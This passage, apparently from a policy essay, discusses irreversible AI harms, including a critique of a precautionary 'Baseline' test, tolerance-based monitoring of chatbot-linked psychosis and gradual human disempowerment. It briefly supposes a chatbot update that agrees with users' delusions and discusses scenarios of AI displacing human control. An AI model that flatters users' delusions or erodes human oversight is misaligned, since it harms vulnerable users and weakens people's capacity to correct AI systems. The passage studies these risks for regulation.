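A later study by Autor and colleagues, *Places versus People* (2025), followed individual workers and found that the number of jobs in the affected areas had more than recovered by 2019, mainly because young people and immigrants took new jobs in services such as health care and retail. Former factory workers rarely moved into those jobs and did not fully make up their lost earnings. The harm could reasonably be called reversible for the areas but not for these workers.

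AI may affect people at the start of their careers first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. They found no similar decline among experienced workers in the same occupations. Economists still dispute how much of the decline AI caused. If companies mostly stop hiring beginners, the harm may be hard to notice because nobody loses a job or has an event to complain about.

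Duseja is right to assign these losses to economic policy, since the system could pass a safety test and still cause them. But the China shock suggests that help arriving after an area's employment has fallen may suit the next generation of workers better than the people who lost their jobs. To help those people, a government would have to start earlier, for example by paying for retraining while the translators still have clients.

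### Two cases that fit the Baseline badly

The Baseline gives sensible results for a wrongly refused loan and a fake recording, but less sensible ones for a single death and a leaked design for a dangerous virus.

| Case | Impossible to restore | Relational depth | Fast diffusion | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank wrongly refuses a loan and grants it a month later | No | No | No | Ordinary remedies |
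| A fake recording destroys trust in elections | Probably | Yes | Yes | Precautionary design |
| A patient dies after an AI system gives him low priority | Yes | No | No | Strict liability |
| Someone leaks the design of a dangerous virus | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |

The patient's death is completely irreversible, but it is local and doesn't spread. Strict liability would compensate his family and might make the company more careful. Duseja intends the Baseline to complement existing law, so the AI Act's duties for triage systems would remain. However, a legislator who used the Baseline as the only test for prevention would remove them. More deaths wouldn't necessarily change the result. If the same fault killed one patient a year in each of 300 hospitals and nobody connected the deaths, people would keep trusting their hospitals, and the harm would still lack relational depth.

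The leaked virus design may fit neither route. The leak is too widespread for the local route, because nobody can recall the file and people can copy it faster than any authority can delete it. It may not be "relational" enough for the precautionary route, because its main danger is that people will die, which has little to do with whom they trust.

Duseja could reply, probably correctly, that an epidemic would badly damage trust in governments and between neighbours. But if every sufficiently terrible event counts as relationally deep, the test measures severity, and it would be clearer to call it a severity test.

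Requiring all three tests does keep the precautionary route narrow, which matters because labels and friction inconvenience millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Those safeguards also suit public information much better than biology. A provenance label won't stop anyone from growing a virus. The Baseline makes most sense as a threshold for harms to what a society knows and whom it trusts, and as a general threshold for prevention it leaves out too much. A broader rule could be:

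prevent in advance = impossible to restore AND (grave OR relationally deep OR fast-spreading)

This rule covers the death and the virus, but also ladders, cars and medicines, all of which can kill. That breadth is consistent with existing law, which requires makers of such products to make them safe before selling them, with stricter requirements for medicines than for ladders. The rule determines whether prevention is needed. How much is needed should depend on the likelihood of harm and the cost of the safeguard.

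In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) treat irreversibility as a separate question in a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They ask whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. In their framework, an AI system's help with a biological weapon triggers escalation at once, even if nobody has been hurt. They argue that escalating before harm occurs is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer might see the conversation in which someone designs a virus, while only a hospital sees the patients.

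### Harms without an incident

Unlike a virus leak, which happens on a particular day, some harms affect many people a little at a time, without a clear start or end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". Their examples include psychological harm from chatbots, repeated manipulation and a slow decline in the reliability of public information.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly half a million people, showed possible signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. A law that requires companies to report "incidents" works badly here. If these signs count as an incident, the duty to report never ends and soon becomes meaningless, but if they don't count, companies don't have to tell the authority about them.

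Assessing events one by one can also hide a harm that does have a clear beginning. Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole pattern scores 4 or 5. Yet even the whole pattern did not reach 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical definitions, because those definitions fit distress and loss of dignity poorly.

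For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea from banking. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers could do something similar. They would first agree on common definitions of the harms, then measure those harms continuously. Someone would then set limits, and developers would have to report any breach.

Suppose a company checks a random million users every week and finds about 700 with signs of psychosis or mania. The count would usually vary by chance between about 650 and 750, so the regulator sets the limit at 800. An update then makes the chatbot more likely to agree with delusions, and the count rises to 900. The company has to report the increase, although no single conversation would have counted as an incident.

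How well the limit works depends on the baseline. If the count rises from 700 by 1% a week, it passes 800 in the 14th week. But if the company resets its baseline every four weeks and sets the limit 14% above the new one, the rise never triggers a report, and after a year the count is about 1,170. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it doesn't help if the chatbot was already harming people when the measurements began, because the original 700 then counts as normal.

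A rise in the count also does not prove that the chatbot caused it, since people with psychosis use chatbots too. The company could find out by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and comparing the two groups.

An alert would also come too late for some people. If 700 million people use the chatbot, an extra 200 cases per million is 140,000 people, and some of them may do something irreversible that week. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would cut the number to 1,400 and still leave seven million users to sample from. Tolerance-based monitoring therefore works best with gradual releases.

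### Gradual disempowerment

A much larger harm might also arrive without an incident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could slowly and permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts from the observation that these systems serve people partly because they need people. American workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government funded by taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, that reason weakens, much as it has in some countries funded by oil.

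Kulveit and colleagues think the usual ways for voters and consumers to resist would weaken at the same time. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying. A state that supports unemployed citizens protects them from poverty, but it also gains economic power over them. Each company or country also has a reason to keep handing decisions to AI, because it may otherwise lose to competitors. People might stay prosperous throughout, or in the worst case they might be unable to afford land, energy and food that AI systems use more profitably.

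Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this unconvincing as a prediction because it covers feedback that makes the problem worse in detail but includes very little about feedback that could slow it down. People would notice what was happening, argue about it and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Countries would also follow different paths, and the EU's labour protections might absorb shocks that would cause serious conflict elsewhere.

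These criticisms are fair, and they suggest that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely. But resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers did little to stop the machines. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI, but they had leverage because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose this kind of leverage. If they are right, resistance is more likely to work if it comes early.

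*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes disempowerment from permanent disempowerment, in which people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. This distinction is useful to regulators because they may be able to check the means of recovery more easily than they can measure influence. For instance, they can ask whether a new government could still change how an AI system decides benefit claims, and whether anyone remembers how to decide them by hand.

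### Who could measure these harms

AI companies, which have most of the data on conversations, have the least reason to publish bad news. Their figures are also hard to compare, because OpenAI counts signs of mental illness while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", and the two overlap only partly. An authority could set common definitions and have outside researchers check the counts while protecting users' privacy.

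In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000, though the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't treat following an AI system's advice as harmful in itself. They also suggest a link to the gradual scenario, because before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. Those teams may win while producing work that reflects their human members' values less and less.

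However, company records would leave out a great deal. Gomez and colleagues studied influence campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence. Journalists, intelligence agencies and media auditors uncovered those campaigns, and even complete access to every developer's data wouldn't have revealed the pattern. National statistics offices are better placed to track jobs and wages.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws have become. A fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 50% would be striking because that share has been so stable. An increase in legal complexity would be less informative, because laws were becoming more complex long before anyone used AI to write them.

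Deciding at what level such a number becomes dangerous is harder. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) proposes "Silicon Boundaries" in nine areas, from mental health to financial markets, beyond which AI might cause irreversible social damage. They are modeled on planetary boundaries, the limits scientists have proposed for environmental problems such as climate change. A limit could prompt a government to act before the damage is obvious. But scientists know much more about how ice melts than about how democracies fail, so any precise social boundary would be partly a guess for now.

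### Whether this is a matter for politics

Many people would say that safety rules are the wrong place to deal with slow social change. Voters disagree about how many translators a country should have and how much time its teenagers should spend talking to chatbots. A regulator who settled these questions in the name of preventing irreversible harm would be making decisions that belong to voters.

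The objection is strongest for culture and belief. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that a state with the power to protect people from harmful cultural change would gain enormous influence over how its citizens understand the world. A government could use the power to ban "epistemic contagion" against its critics.

Measurement is less threatening, because a statistics office could publish figures on AI as it does the unemployment rate, without deciding what the government should do about them. Gomez and colleagues similarly offer their thresholds for legitimate decision-makers to debate. Voters would also have to weigh the downsides of delay, and *The deferral trap* calls restraint in adopting AI an understandable but incomplete response to its risks.

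Rules can also protect voters' ability to change their minds, without telling them what to choose. *Avoiding the iron cage of AI technocracy* proposes a "forgiveness factor", under which officials would consider possible harm and reversibility before building AI into public infrastructure, and would give people ways to challenge the AI's decisions.

For example, a benefits agency that replaces 200 caseworkers with an AI system could keep 20 of them to decide a tenth of the claims by hand. If a later government wants to return to human caseworkers, and each caseworker can train three others a year, the agency will have 80 after one year and more than 200 before the end of the second. If the agency keeps none, it will have to rebuild the skill from old manuals. At €60,000 each, the 20 caseworkers cost €1.2 million a year, and a parliament can decide whether the option of going back is worth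 that much.
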